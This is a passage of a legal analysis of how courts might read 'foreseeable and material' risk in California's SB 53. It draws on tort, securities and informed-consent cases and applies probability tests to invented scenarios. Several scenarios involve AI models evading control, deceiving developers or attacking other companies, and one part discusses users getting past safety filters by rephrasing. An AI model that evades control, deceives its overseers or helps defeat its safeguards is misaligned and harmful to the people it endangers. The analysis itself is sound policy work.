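The detailed level also allows a developer to divide one risk into many small ones. Suppose Tamarack's team lists 400 combinations of pathogen and route, no two of which could happen in the same attack, and gives each a 1 in 200,000 chance. A manager could reasonably conclude that each combination is too remote to plan for, but together they add up to a 1 in 500 chance of some kind of biological attack. Dividing the risk more finely does not change that total, so whether the risk is foreseeable should not depend on the length of the list.

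Judges sometimes choose a description between the broad and the narrow. An opinion on the California Courts website concerns Johnny Blaine Kesner Jr., who developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. The justices held that employers must take reasonable care where it is "reasonably foreseeable" that workers will carry asbestos home on their clothes or belongings. They limited this duty to members of the worker's household, rather than everyone a worker might meet, because the duty rests on the regular and intense contact that happens in a home. They did not require an employer to foresee which relative would fall ill.

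### When somebody else chooses to do harm

A model's help with a weapon will usually lead to harm only if a user intends harm. California courts are more cautious about finding third-party crimes foreseeable than accidents, and a developer could cite cases on such crimes to argue that a terrorist's decision makes the harm unforeseeable.

In June 1985 a man raped an employee, known in the case as Ann M., at the photo store where she worked in a San Diego shopping center. She sued the center's owners for failing to provide security patrols. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the Supreme Court of California weighed the foreseeability of such a crime against the burden of preventing it. Because guards are expensive and nobody knows how many patrols would be enough to deter a criminal, the majority required "a high degree of foreseeability" before a landlord had to hire guards.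 It ruled against Ann M., writing that a plaintiff could "rarely, if ever" prove that degree of foreseeability without earlier violent crimes of a similar kind on the premises.

In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), the parents of two children sued a child care center after Steven Abrams killed the children by deliberately driving his car through its playground fence in Costa Mesa. The Court of Appeal described the event as a car leaving the road and coming through the fence, which it considered foreseeable. The Supreme Court of California described it as a premeditated murder, called it "impossible to anticipate" and ruled for the center. The outcome didn't depend entirely on that description, because the court added that even an accidental intrusion was not foreseeable at this playground, where the only earlier incident was a freak accident with a runaway mail truck. Justices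 Moreno and Werdegar agreed with the result for that second reason alone. They were reluctant to make a landowner's liability depend on the driver's state of mind, which may be hard to establish if the driver dies in the crash.

These rulings fit SB 53 poorly, mainly because of the statute's own text. The definition covers expert-level help with biological, chemical and other weapons. If a malicious choice automatically made a risk unforeseeable, that part of the definition would cover little more than accidents, which would be a strange reading. The findings in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

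In negligence law, a third party's crime doesn't always break the chain of causation, either. In *Bigbee* the justices quoted an older version of the Restatement, which says that a third person's act, even a criminal one, does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is the hazard that made the defendant negligent. Misuse by a hostile user is one of the main hazards developers test their models for.

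*Ann M.* itself gives a reason to require less foreseeability under SB 53. The majority endorsed a sliding scale, on which "a lesser degree of foreseeability may be required" if simple measures would prevent the harm or there are strong policy reasons for preventing it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess risks and publish information about them, which is much less burdensome than abandoning a model or guarding every place where someone might use it. The argument is limited because serious testing is expensive and SB 53's definition contains no sliding scale.

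The developer's role also differs from a landlord's because a developer whose model explains how to release a pathogen supplies part of the means of attack. The owners of the shopping center did not supply the attacker's knife. The court in *Wiener* worried that it is extremely difficult to deprive a determined criminal of every means to his goal, but that concern is weaker if the model provides expertise the criminal couldn't easily get elsewhere.

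A closer comparison is with people who leave dangerous equipment where others can take it. The Supreme Court of California reviewed those cases in *Cabral*. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), it had held that a woman who left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition had no duty to protect others from a thief's careless driving. In later cases the court did find a duty, because of the characteristics of the vehicle or equipment or the way its owner had left it exposed. The theft of weights from a model that can help with weapons seems closer to those later cases than to the theft of an ordinary parked car. A court might still want stronger evidence that deliberate misuse was foreseeable than it would for an accident, but the user's malice alone should not put a risk outside the definition.

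### Disasters without a precedent

A developer can object more simply that nobody can foresee the first disaster of its kind. *Ann M.* supports this view because it emphasizes earlier incidents, and so does a trial ruling that followed John Oliver Huberty's 1984 attack on a McDonald's in San Ysidro, in which he killed 21 people and injured 19. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's Isn't Liable in Massacre, Court Ruling Says* (1986) reports that a San Diego judge rejected the survivors' claim that the company had been negligent about basic security. The developer can argue that if courts would not expect a restaurant chain to foresee a massacre by a gunman, they should not expect an AI company to foresee a kind of massacre that has never happened.

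Justice Mosk attacked this reasoning in his *Ann M.* dissent, largely by quoting a unanimous 1985 decision that the majority was retreating from. He argued that a rule requiring earlier incidents means that "the first victim always loses" and gives a landowner "one free assault". He also quoted a passage from a 1975 case that bears directly on AI, which said that an accident's never having happened before does not show that nobody could reasonably have anticipated it. Waiting for a first incident under SB 53 would mean waiting for a full-scale catastrophe, rather than for one terrible crime at a shopping center.

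The *Ann M.* majority said in a footnote that violent crime at a very similar business close by might be enough to make a crime foreseeable, even without earlier incidents on the same property. By analogy, an incident at one AI company, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents, could put other developers on notice even if their own agents have never attacked anyone.

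Courts ruled both ways on foreseeability in the litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001. *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a ruling by Judge Hellerstein of the United States District Court, S.D. New York, held at an early stage of the case that the defendants owed duties to the people suing them. He accepted that terrorists might never before have deliberately flown planes into buildings. But according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), he found that the airlines could reasonably foresee crashes "causing death and destruction on the ground" if hijackers took control.

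In 2012 the same judge ruled against a negligence claim over the loss of Tower 7, which no plane had hit. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) describes a much longer chain of events: hijackers would have to crash a flight into 1 World Trade Center, and that tower would have to fall and cause Tower 7 to collapse. These federal trial rulings from New York would not bind a California court, but they suggest a sensible distinction between new causes of familiar harms and harms that require a long chain of events. A model that helps somebody release a pathogen would be a new cause of a familiar kind of harm. If the resulting outbreak kept so many operators at home that a chemical plant exploded, the explosion would be much harder to foresee.

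The Legislature's findings help to answer the novelty objection because they list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as sources of concern. With those dangers written into the act, a developer can hardly claim that no thoughtful person would have considered them. In *Cabral* the justices gave similar weight to published safety guidance. California's transportation department recommended keeping at least 30 feet beside a freeway clear of fixed objects, and this guidance supported the conclusion that collisions there were foreseeable. Ralphs' own transportation manager had also told drivers not to stop beside freeways because he thought it was dangerous. A developer that publishes a plan for preventing biological misuse has recognized a danger in much the same way.

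The findings describe a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose these risks unless developers take reasonable precautions. That makes the general kinds of disaster foreseeable, but it does not establish that a particular model can contribute to one, or that the chance is high enough to deserve attention. A developer can reasonably contest those points, but it has a much weaker case if it relies only on the lack of a precedent.

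### Whether a developer that tests less foresees less

If only the risks a developer actually foresaw counted under the law, ignorance would be a defense. A developer that ran no biology tests, for example, would have no alarming results on file. The company that tested most carefully would have the most risks to disclose.

Suppose Tamarack and Larkmoor, an invented competitor, train nearly identical models. Tamarack spends $3 million on tests and learns that its model can guide a beginner through several difficult steps in making a pathogen. Larkmoor runs no such tests. Under an objective standard, a court would ask what Larkmoor would have learned with reasonable care. If reasonable developers run these tests, Larkmoor should have known roughly what Tamarack found. If only actual foresight counted, Tamarack would have a foreseeable risk and Larkmoor would not, although the danger is the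 same.

The Supreme Court of California recognized a duty of this kind in *Ann M.*, where it wrote that landowners must use "reasonable care to discover" crimes that people are committing, or are likely to commit, on their land. But the case also shows how much a lack of recorded crimes can help a defendant. Ann M. described bank robberies and purse snatchings at the shopping center but could not show that the owners knew of them. The court accepted the owners' evidence that they routinely recorded violent crimes and had no record of any before the rape. A lack of bad results means little if nobody looked for them, so on the same reasoning, Larkmoor would need to show that it had a real testing program that found nothing.

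Even so, an objective test doesn't fully remove the incentive to avoid testing. Tamarack has a record of its results, while anyone accusing Larkmoor has to establish what tests would have shown. Outsiders can try to run those tests on a public model, but not on one that Larkmoor uses only internally. Results from similar models would help, though models of about the same size can differ a good deal in their knowledge of viruses.

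Another danger is that the standard of reasonable care will fall if the whole industry tests less. Courts in negligence cases do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable, but in a field this new they may have little else to compare a developer's conduct with.

SB 53 closes part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks. Its rule against materially false or misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers, and good faith does not excuse an unreasonable statement. If Larkmoor announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk without ever having checked, its managers would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, even if they sincerely believed it.

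## How likely is likely enough to be material

Under SB 53, a foreseeable risk counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is also "material". Lawyers generally use that word for something significant enough to matter, but there are several ways to turn the idea into a test. Three are plausible here:

- On the triviality reading, a risk is material if it is more than trivial or theoretical.
- On the decision reading, a risk is material if a reasonable person would consider it important when making a decision.
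- On the expected-harm reading, a risk is material if its probability multiplied by the size of the harm is large enough.

A judge would probably conclude that whether a risk is "material" depends at least partly on its probability. Every event in the definition already involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so if size alone made a risk material, the word would exclude nothing. Courts try to avoid reading a statute in a way that gives one of its words no effect.

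The triviality reading has a milder version of the same problem. Under *Bigbee*, the phone booth case, an event is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a sensible person would take it into account. That test already excludes most trivial risks, so on this reading "material" would add little to "foreseeable".

Some of the act's wording suggests a fairly low bar, though. The whistleblower rules protect an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Legislature would hardly have needed those words if every catastrophic risk were a substantial danger. According to a finding in AGORA's copy of the act, smaller companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", which suggests that some catastrophic risks are less than significant. Drafters don't always choose adjectives this carefully, but both phrases make it harder for a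 developer to argue that "material" means "grave".

### How courts decide what is material

Securities law has the most developed case law on the word "material." Its starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. When the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National, Northway, a shareholder, complained that their statement left out important facts, including that National's president also chaired TSC's board.

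The Court of Appeals had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found that standard too low and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed the shareholder's vote. Justice Marshall worried that under a lower standard, nervous managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Similarly, readers of a transparency report under SB 53 could miss the one serious danger if it were listed among hundreds of remote scenarios.

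An unlikely event can be material. "Substantial likelihood" describes how confident a court must be that the shareholder would care, not how likely the event is. If a company has a 2 percent chance of going bankrupt this year, there is a very substantial likelihood that an investor would want to know about it.

Marshall also wrote that courts should resolve doubts about the importance of information in favor of the people the law protects, partly because management controls what the statement contains. That reasoning applies well to SB 53, since a developer controls both its reports and most of the evidence behind them.

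The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) is closer to SB 53's problem because it concerned an event that might never happen. Starting in September 1976, executives of Combustion Engineering and a smaller company, Basic, discussed a merger. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

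Basic wanted a clear rule under which merger talks become material only once the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that rule and, for uncertain events, endorsed an older test that balances "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude". The most important thing that can happen to a small company is a merger in which it disappears, so talks about one can be material early, even though most such talks probably fail. The Court mentioned board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as signs of how likely a merger was, but wrote that no single event short of closing the deal was necessary or sufficient to make talks material.

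NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarizes this test as probability multiplied by magnitude, whereas the opinion uses the word "balancing". The difference matters for extreme scenarios. Under multiplication, a one-in-a-billion chance that everybody on Earth dies has an expected toll of about eight people, higher than that of many ordinary industrial hazards. A judge who balances probability and magnitude can still decide that a one-in-a-billion chance is too remote to be material.

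The justices in *Basic* adopted the reasonable-investor test from *TSC* and balanced probability and magnitude to apply it to events that may not occur. The decision reading and the expected-harm reading of SB 53 could be combined in the same way, with expected harm as the main evidence of whether a reasonable person would care.

In 2011 the Supreme Court also declined to set a statistical cutoff. Matrixx Initiatives had not told investors about reports that its cold remedy Zicam caused people to lose their sense of smell. According to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the justices held 9–0 that investors could sue over such an omission even if the number of cases was not statistically significant. Statistical significance is relevant but "not dispositive in every case", according to a passage quoted in vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality*.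 Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Limited adverse-event reports can be relevant to investors, says Supreme Court* (2011) noted that drug makers still do not have to disclose every report they receive. Statistical significance concerns the strength of the evidence linking a drug to an injury, not the probability of the injury. But since the Court rejected a numerical cutoff for the evidence, it seems unlikely to set one for the probability.

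California's own rules on which risks a person must be told about come from medicine. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), a patient sued his surgeon, partly for failing to disclose the inherent risks of an operation. The California Supreme Court said that a doctor must disclose all information "relevant to a meaningful decisional process". Justia's *CACI No. 532. Informed Consent* still lists that line among the authorities for California's jury instruction.

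A jury instruction quoted in a case before the California Courts of Appeal (2002) defines material information as what a reasonable person "in the patient's position" would consider important when deciding whether to accept a procedure. Under the instruction, a doctor need not mention a danger if the procedure is simple and the danger is both remote and "commonly understood to be remote", or discuss minor risks of common procedures that very seldom cause serious harm. Doctors cannot justify silence about a risk of death or serious injury by pointing to the custom of other doctors. A later California ruling, excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, states that doctors must disclose such a risk whenever it is material to the patient's decision, "regardless of the custom in the profession".

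*Cobbs* is in some ways a better guide to SB 53 than the securities cases, because it is California law and concerns physical dangers rather than share prices. It also suggests that a developer could not defend an omission merely by showing that its competitors omit the same risk. The doctor's exception for remote dangers would rarely help a developer, though, because the public has no common understanding of how remote an AI-aided attack is.

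Courts in these securities and medical cases ask whether *information* is material, and the answer can depend on what the listener already knows. In *TSC*, the shareholders already knew that National held half the board seats, so the chairman's identity might have added little. SB 53 instead applies "material" to the risk itself. A risk is no less dangerous because it is widely known, so a developer should not be able to argue that it is immaterial on the grounds that reporting it would tell readers nothing new.

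### Whose decision counts

The reasonable investor would be the wrong standard for judging materiality under SB 53. The balancing test in *Basic* weighs an event "in light of the totality of the company activity". For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a 5 percent chance of seriously injuring 60 strangers might barely affect the share price. If materiality depended on the company's finances, a danger that was material for a small developer would not be material for a very large one.

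In its findings, the Legislature describes a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" and calls for reporting that gives the government and the public timely and accurate information. On the decision reading, then, a risk is material if it would matter to a sensible resident or official who learned of it.

These people have decisions to make. An official at OES might decide whether to run an emergency exercise, and a legislator whether to propose a stricter law. A hospital manager might reconsider connecting a model to patient records. None of them can forbid a release under SB 53 the way a patient can refuse an operation, but they don't need a veto to use the information.

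The two audiences might care about different probabilities. Emergency planners prepare for events that will probably not happen this year, so they would want to know about the risk of a rare epidemic. An ordinary resident could do less with that information. Under SB 53, some documents go to everyone and others only to OES, but the same definition governs both, so a risk cannot be material for one audience and immaterial for the other. It is more sensible to treat a risk as material if it would matter to either audience, since the act is for both and courts must construe it liberally.

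This also distinguishes the two adjectives. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would anticipate it, and material if people outside the company would consider it important once they knew about it.

### Three risks and two numerical tests

A test of importance still leaves room for argument over particular risks. Suppose Tamarack, the invented AI company, identifies three dangers from a new model over the coming year, each of which meets every other part of the definition:

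- In the hospital scenario, the model evades control and disrupts medical equipment, which seriously injures 60 patients.
- In the epidemic scenario, somebody uses the model's expert-level help to release a pathogen that kills a million people.
- In the chemical scenario, somebody uses the model to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people.

One possible test is a probability floor, under which a risk is material if its chance of occurring is at least 1 percent a year. Another is an expected-harm test, under which a risk is material if its annual probability multiplied by the number of casualties is at least 1. Neither threshold comes from the statute.

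| Scenario | Chance per year | Casualties | Expected casualties per year | Meets the 1% floor? | Expected harm of at least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10% | 60 serious injuries | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 deaths | 100 | No | Yes |
| Chemical | 1 in 1,000,000 | 60 deaths | 0.00006 | No | No |

Under the 1 percent floor, only the hospital scenario is material. The expected-harm test also covers the epidemic, and the floor's exclusion of it is hard to defend. A law meant to warn people about catastrophes would cover 60 injuries but not a million deaths, even though the epidemic's expected toll is more than 16 times that of the hospital scenario. Engineered epidemics are also among the dangers that the Legislature named.

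The floor does have a practical advantage, because estimates as small as 1 in 10,000 are very hard to check. If the true chance of the epidemic were 1 in 10 million, its expected toll would be 0.1 and it would fail the second test too. Tamarack's staff may have no reliable way to tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. With a 1 percent floor, they wouldn't need to, since both figures fall far below it.

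An expected-harm test isn't always more inclusive than a 1 percent floor. If the threshold is one expected casualty, an incident with 51 casualties needs a probability of nearly 2 percent to qualify, while an incident with a million needs only 1 in a million. The two tests agree at 100 casualties. For smaller incidents, the 1 percent floor is easier to meet. A 1.5 percent chance of killing 60 people would pass the floor but fail the expected-harm test, because the expected toll is only 0.9.

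The result also depends on the weight given to serious injuries. The table counts each one the same as a death, as the statute's casualty threshold does. If an injury counted for a tenth of a death, the hospital scenario would score 0.6 and fail.

Comparing property damage with casualties requires a conversion rate. The definition's alternative thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion imply about $20 million per casualty, although nothing suggests that the Legislature meant to set such a price. At that rate, Tamarack's other scenario, in which an escaped agent destroys $1.6 billion in records and equipment, has an expected harm equivalent to four casualties if the chance is 1 in 20, or 0.08 if it is 1 in 1,000. If the two colleagues who disagreed about that risk compromised on 1 in 1,000, they could at least agree that it was not material, because it would fail both tests. With a threshold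 of 0.05, they would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate.

On the decision reading, the hospital and epidemic scenarios both look material, because an official would want to know about either. Few people would do anything differently on hearing of a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths, so the chemical scenario probably isn't material, unless a developer has many such risks that add up to a larger one.

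### The period, the models and the doubt

A legislature that wanted a numerical test would have to settle more than the number. A probability means little without a period, and SB 53 does not give one. If a disaster has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year, its chance over five years is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^5 ≈ 1.5 percent

The risk is below a 1 percent floor over one year but meets it over five. A developer could also lower any probability by choosing a shorter period. For example, the hospital scenario's 10 percent risk per year is only about 1 in 3,500 per day.

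The act gives conflicting hints about the period over which to measure risk. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and normally send OES a summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months. They publish a transparency report when they release a model, which suggests looking ahead over the model's time in use. That period may have no end if the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. A year seems the most workable period for comparing risks, provided that the developer also mentions dangers that will grow later.

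The act also does not specify whether to count risk for each model or across all of a developer's models. Suppose Tamarack runs five models, and each has an independent 0.4 percent yearly chance of causing an incident with 60 casualties. Each model falls below the 1 percent floor and has an expected toll of 0.24 casualties a year. Together, the models have about a 2 percent yearly chance of at least one such incident and an expected toll of 1.2, which passes both tests.

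The definition refers to a developer's work with "a frontier model", and a transparency report covers risks from "the frontier model", so it is natural to assess the risk of each model separately in those reports. The duty to inform OES concerns internal use of the developer's "frontier models", so a combined figure for all of them would make more sense there. This wording is weak evidence, however, because legal drafters often use the singular to cover the plural too. Under either approach, a developer may add up the chances of separate disasters, although the single-incident rule prevents adding up their casualties.

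Materiality is hardest to judge when the probability itself is uncertain. Suppose an attack would kill 2,000 people. Tamarack's biologists are 90 percent sure that the chance of the attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, but they see a 10 percent chance that they have badly misjudged the model and that the true figure is 5 percent.

Their best guess gives an expected toll of 0.02, which looks negligible. If they average the two figures according to their confidence in each, the probability comes to about 0.5 percent:

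(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005

The expected toll is then about 10 deaths. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that their best guess is wrong.

An expected-harm test should use the average, because it reflects everything the biologists believe, including the doubt that the best guess leaves out. A cautious regulator might go further and use the 5 percent figure, the only one of the three that would pass a 1 percent floor. Marshall's principle about resolving doubts in favor of the protected group supports giving the bad case some weight. It doesn't justify treating every imaginable bad case as true, because then the risk from any poorly understood model would be material by default.

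### An attempt to derive limits from expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to calculate common limits for AI companies, mainly from expected harm. They used SB 53's $1 billion figure as one of their benchmarks. When they describe the act, they define catastrophic risks by the harm alone and leave out the words "foreseeable and material".

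For cyberattacks, the authors divide the danger into pathways, such as phishing by low-skilled criminals or intrusions by a hostile state. The expected yearly harm from a pathway is

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. They calculate this once for a world without AI assistance and once with it, and subtract the first result from the second. To take invented numbers, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the harm rises to $22.5 million, of which the model accounts for $12.5 million.

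The authors then add up the pathways and adjust the total for how people access the model. They set exposure through a public API (an interface that lets any customer's software use the model) at 1. More restricted access gets a lower figure, and published weights can get a higher one because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Their calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, offered through a public API, would add $67.9 billion in expected harm a year. Reducing that to $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level, or to about 0.74 percent for a $500 million benchmark.

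The $500 billion figure is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the results scale with it, the additional harm could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion from this uncertainty alone. The authors also left out AI's benefits to defenders, which might be largest against common, low-skill crime. That kind of crime accounts for $49.65 billion of their total, so about $18 billion would remain even if defenders prevented all of it. In the authors' model, the additional harm from public access would therefore exceed a $1 billion benchmark even if the inputs were considerably off. They describe the success rates, attack volumes and access figures as their own illustrative assumptions.

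None of this shows that such a model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Their $67.9 billion figure is a yearly total over many attacks, and most of it comes from crimes that are each far too small to count under the act. A million frauds of $2,000 each cause $2 billion in harm. A 20 percent chance of one $10 billion attack has the same expected harm, but only the attack would be an incident that SB 53 covers.

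One could adapt the method by counting only incidents above the statutory thresholds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make 40 serious attempts a year with a model's help, that 5 percent succeed, and that 1 percent of successes do more than $1 billion in damage. That gives 0.02 such incidents a year, or roughly a 2 percent yearly chance of at least one. Nobody has good data for a figure like the 1 percent, because billion-dollar attacks are so rare.

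The paper's approach yields even less for biological attacks. It multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, from planning to release. If a model makes one stage five times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed, but it can remain very unlikely if the physical stages are hard enough. The paper counts harm in casualties and connects it to SB 53's threshold of more than 50, but it assigns no figures for the number of attempts or the expected toll. It concludes that the available evidence is too thin for a quantitative limit.

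For cyber risk they do propose a limit, but it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had managed it. To guard against flukes, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, so the rule offers less protection than they suggest.

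The method could still help to fill the gap in SB 53. A company using it has to show which assumptions produce its conclusion, and two companies can compare their assumptions. The method cannot determine how much expected harm is "material", because that is a choice about values and the statute's purpose. If the cutoff were $1 billion a year in expected harm, a 50% chance of a $1.5 billion incident that year would fall short, at $750 million, though hardly anybody would call that risk immaterial. If each casualty is valued at $20 million, a threshold of one expected casualty a year is 50 times stricter than the $1 billion cutoff.

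### The same word elsewhere in the act

The Legislature also used "material" or "materially" to describe several other things in SB 53, and courts usually presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What has to be significant |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Definition of catastrophic risk | The risk |
| "materially contribute" | The same definition and one of its exclusions | The part that the developer or model plays in causing the harm |
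| "materially false or misleading" | Ban on false statements | The error or omission |
| "material modification" | Rule on changes to a published framework | The change |
| "other material modifications" | Rule for counting a model's computing power | The later work on the model |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Definition of a critical safety incident | The rise in the risk |

The phrases all use "material" to mean significant enough to matter for the purpose at hand. The word cannot stand for a single probability in all of them, because a change to a framework either has happened or has not, and the chance of a disaster does not determine whether a developer has rewritten an important paragraph.

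For a false statement, that purpose is to inform the reader, and "materially false or misleading" closely resembles the wording in the securities cases. A court would very likely borrow the *TSC* test and ask whether a reasonable reader would have considered the truth important. The rule on framework changes has a similar purpose, since a developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If "material" means "important to a reader's judgment" in both places, consistency favors giving it the same meaning in "material risk".

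"Materially contribute" fits this pattern less well because it is about causation, and the size of a model's contribution to a disaster doesn't depend on whether anyone considers it important. A developer could therefore argue that the meaning of "material" changes with the word it modifies. That is partly true, but it doesn't help the developer much. If the same core meaning applies, a contribution has to be large enough to matter to whether the harm happens, and a risk has to be large enough to matter to the people it threatens.

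Because the phrase is "materially increased *catastrophic risk*", a consistent reading would require both a material increase and a resulting risk that is itself material. Suppose a model deceives its developer and thereby raises the chance of a 60-death incident from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The risk has grown a hundredfold, but it would not qualify because the expected toll is still only 0.0006 deaths. An increase from 10 percent to 10.01 percent would also fail, since the change is immaterial even though the risk is material.

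The act uses "substantial" as well as "material". A developer needs a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but has to justify any "material modification" of its framework, and the whistleblower rules refer to a "substantial danger". If the Legislature chose these words deliberately, "material" is probably the lower standard.

### For and against a number

The Legislature set numbers elsewhere in the act for computing power, revenue, casualties, property damage and reporting deadlines. A number for probability would let two developers with the same estimate reach the same answer about whether a risk is material, and would answer the Chamber of Progress's complaint that the definition was vague. It would also make it harder for a company to relax its idea of materiality whenever a promising model came close to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that if one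 company adopts a weaker or vaguer trigger, its competitors have a reason to follow.

The first argument against a numerical threshold is that risk estimates are too imprecise. Nobody can distinguish a 0.9 percent chance of an AI-aided massacre from a 1.1 percent chance, but under a 1 percent threshold the legal result would depend on that difference. The people making the estimate would also work for the company that benefits from a lower figure. They could get below the threshold without lying, by modestly changing one assumption, such as how many criminals would try a certain attack.

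A fixed line can also be wrong in principle. In *Basic* the justices accepted that a bright-line rule is easier to follow, but wrote that treating one fact as decisive must be "over- or underinclusive". A 1 percent floor would be underinclusive because it leaves out the epidemic. The justices also rejected the idea that disclosing uncertain news would merely confuse people, quoting a lower court's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Readers of a transparency report can likewise understand that a risk is unlikely, as long as the developer tells them how unlikely.

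But an open standard works better in securities law than it is likely to under SB 53. Securities regulators can advise on what materiality requires, and in *TSC* the Supreme Court treated their view of the right balance as worth considering. Courts have also decided many disputes brought by investors. SB 53 gives no agency the job of interpreting "material", and only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a poor disclosure. A court might not interpret the word for years, and until then each developer will apply its own interpretation.

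A legislature could get much of the benefit of a numerical threshold without making it decisive. It could presume that a foreseeable risk is material if it has at least a 1 percent yearly chance or an expected toll of at least one casualty, and have risks below both thresholds judged on their facts. The hospital and epidemic scenarios would then count as material unless Tamarack showed good reason otherwise, and low estimates for other risks would not automatically excuse it from disclosing them. Even without a presumption, the Legislature could require each developer to publish its probability estimate, the period and models it covers, and how the developer treated uncertainty about it. Large developers must already describe their capability thresholds, but readers cannot tell how likely a disaster is from a threshold for what a model can do.

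## What evidence could show such a risk, before and after safeguards

Test results can show different things about a catastrophic risk depending on whether the testers leave the model's safeguards on and what they compare the model with. SB 53 gives partial guidance on both.

### Safeguards on or off

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out dangerous questions or answers, and limiting who can use the model.

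Suppose Tamarack, the invented AI company, has built a model that can attack computer networks on its own. Its safety team thinks that if the company released the model without safeguards, there would be a 5 percent chance over the next year that criminals would set it loose and it would do $1.6 billion in damage. The planned safeguards should stop nine out of ten criminal groups, which cuts the chance to about 0.5 percent. Under both numerical tests from the previous section, the risk is material before safeguards and immaterial after them. (At $20 million per casualty, the expected toll falls from four casualties a year to 0.4.)

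SB 53's wording may distinguish inherent risk (before safeguards) from residual risk (after them), though the act doesn't use those terms. Section 22757.12(a), as enacted, requires a large developer's framework to describe, among other things, thresholds for identifying whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and mitigations that address "the potential for catastrophic risks" based on the results. Since the developer chooses its safeguards after assessing the model's capabilities, that assessment has to concern the model without them. Otherwise, a developer that trusted its filters could claim that none of its model's capabilities needed a threshold.

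Elsewhere in the section, the Legislature mostly wrote "catastrophic risk" without "could pose" or "potential for". Transparency reports must summarize "assessments of catastrophic risks", and the ban on false statements covers statements "about catastrophic risk". The definition concerns the risk from what a developer actually does with a model, which includes any filters the developer releases it with. The term alone therefore most naturally means residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.

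The drafters did not follow this pattern consistently, though. Section 22757.12(d) requires developers to send OES summaries of any assessment "of catastrophic risk" from internal use, while section 22757.13 describes the same summaries as covering "the potential for catastrophic risk". The drafters may have thought the two phrases were interchangeable. The framework list also refers to "mitigations of catastrophic risks", which would be an odd phrase if a risk stopped being catastrophic once the mitigations worked.

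A careful developer would report the risk both before and after safeguards. A transparency report has to summarize the assessments done under the developer's framework, and those start with capabilities. A reader who sees only a low residual figure can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the filters stay on the company's servers. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a year and a stolen copy restores the full 5 percent risk, theft adds about 0.1 percentage points to Tamarack's residual risk, bringing it to roughly 0.6 percent. Tamarack has to count this added risk because the definition covers "storage".

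Tamarack also needs evidence that its safeguards stop nine groups in ten. A filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests sounds even better, but a determined user can keep rephrasing. If each of 200 attempts has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent

Real attempts are not independent, and a company may suspend the account long before the 200th. Tamarack could test this by paying skilled people to spend days trying to break its safeguards and recording how soon it catches them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an early, informal test of this kind at MIT, in which students got around several chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Companies have changed their safeguards since then, so the exercise is poor evidence about current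 models.

### The baseline

The working group's advice to focus on marginal risk can be written in terms of probability:

marginal risk = *P*(harm with the model) − *P*(harm without it)

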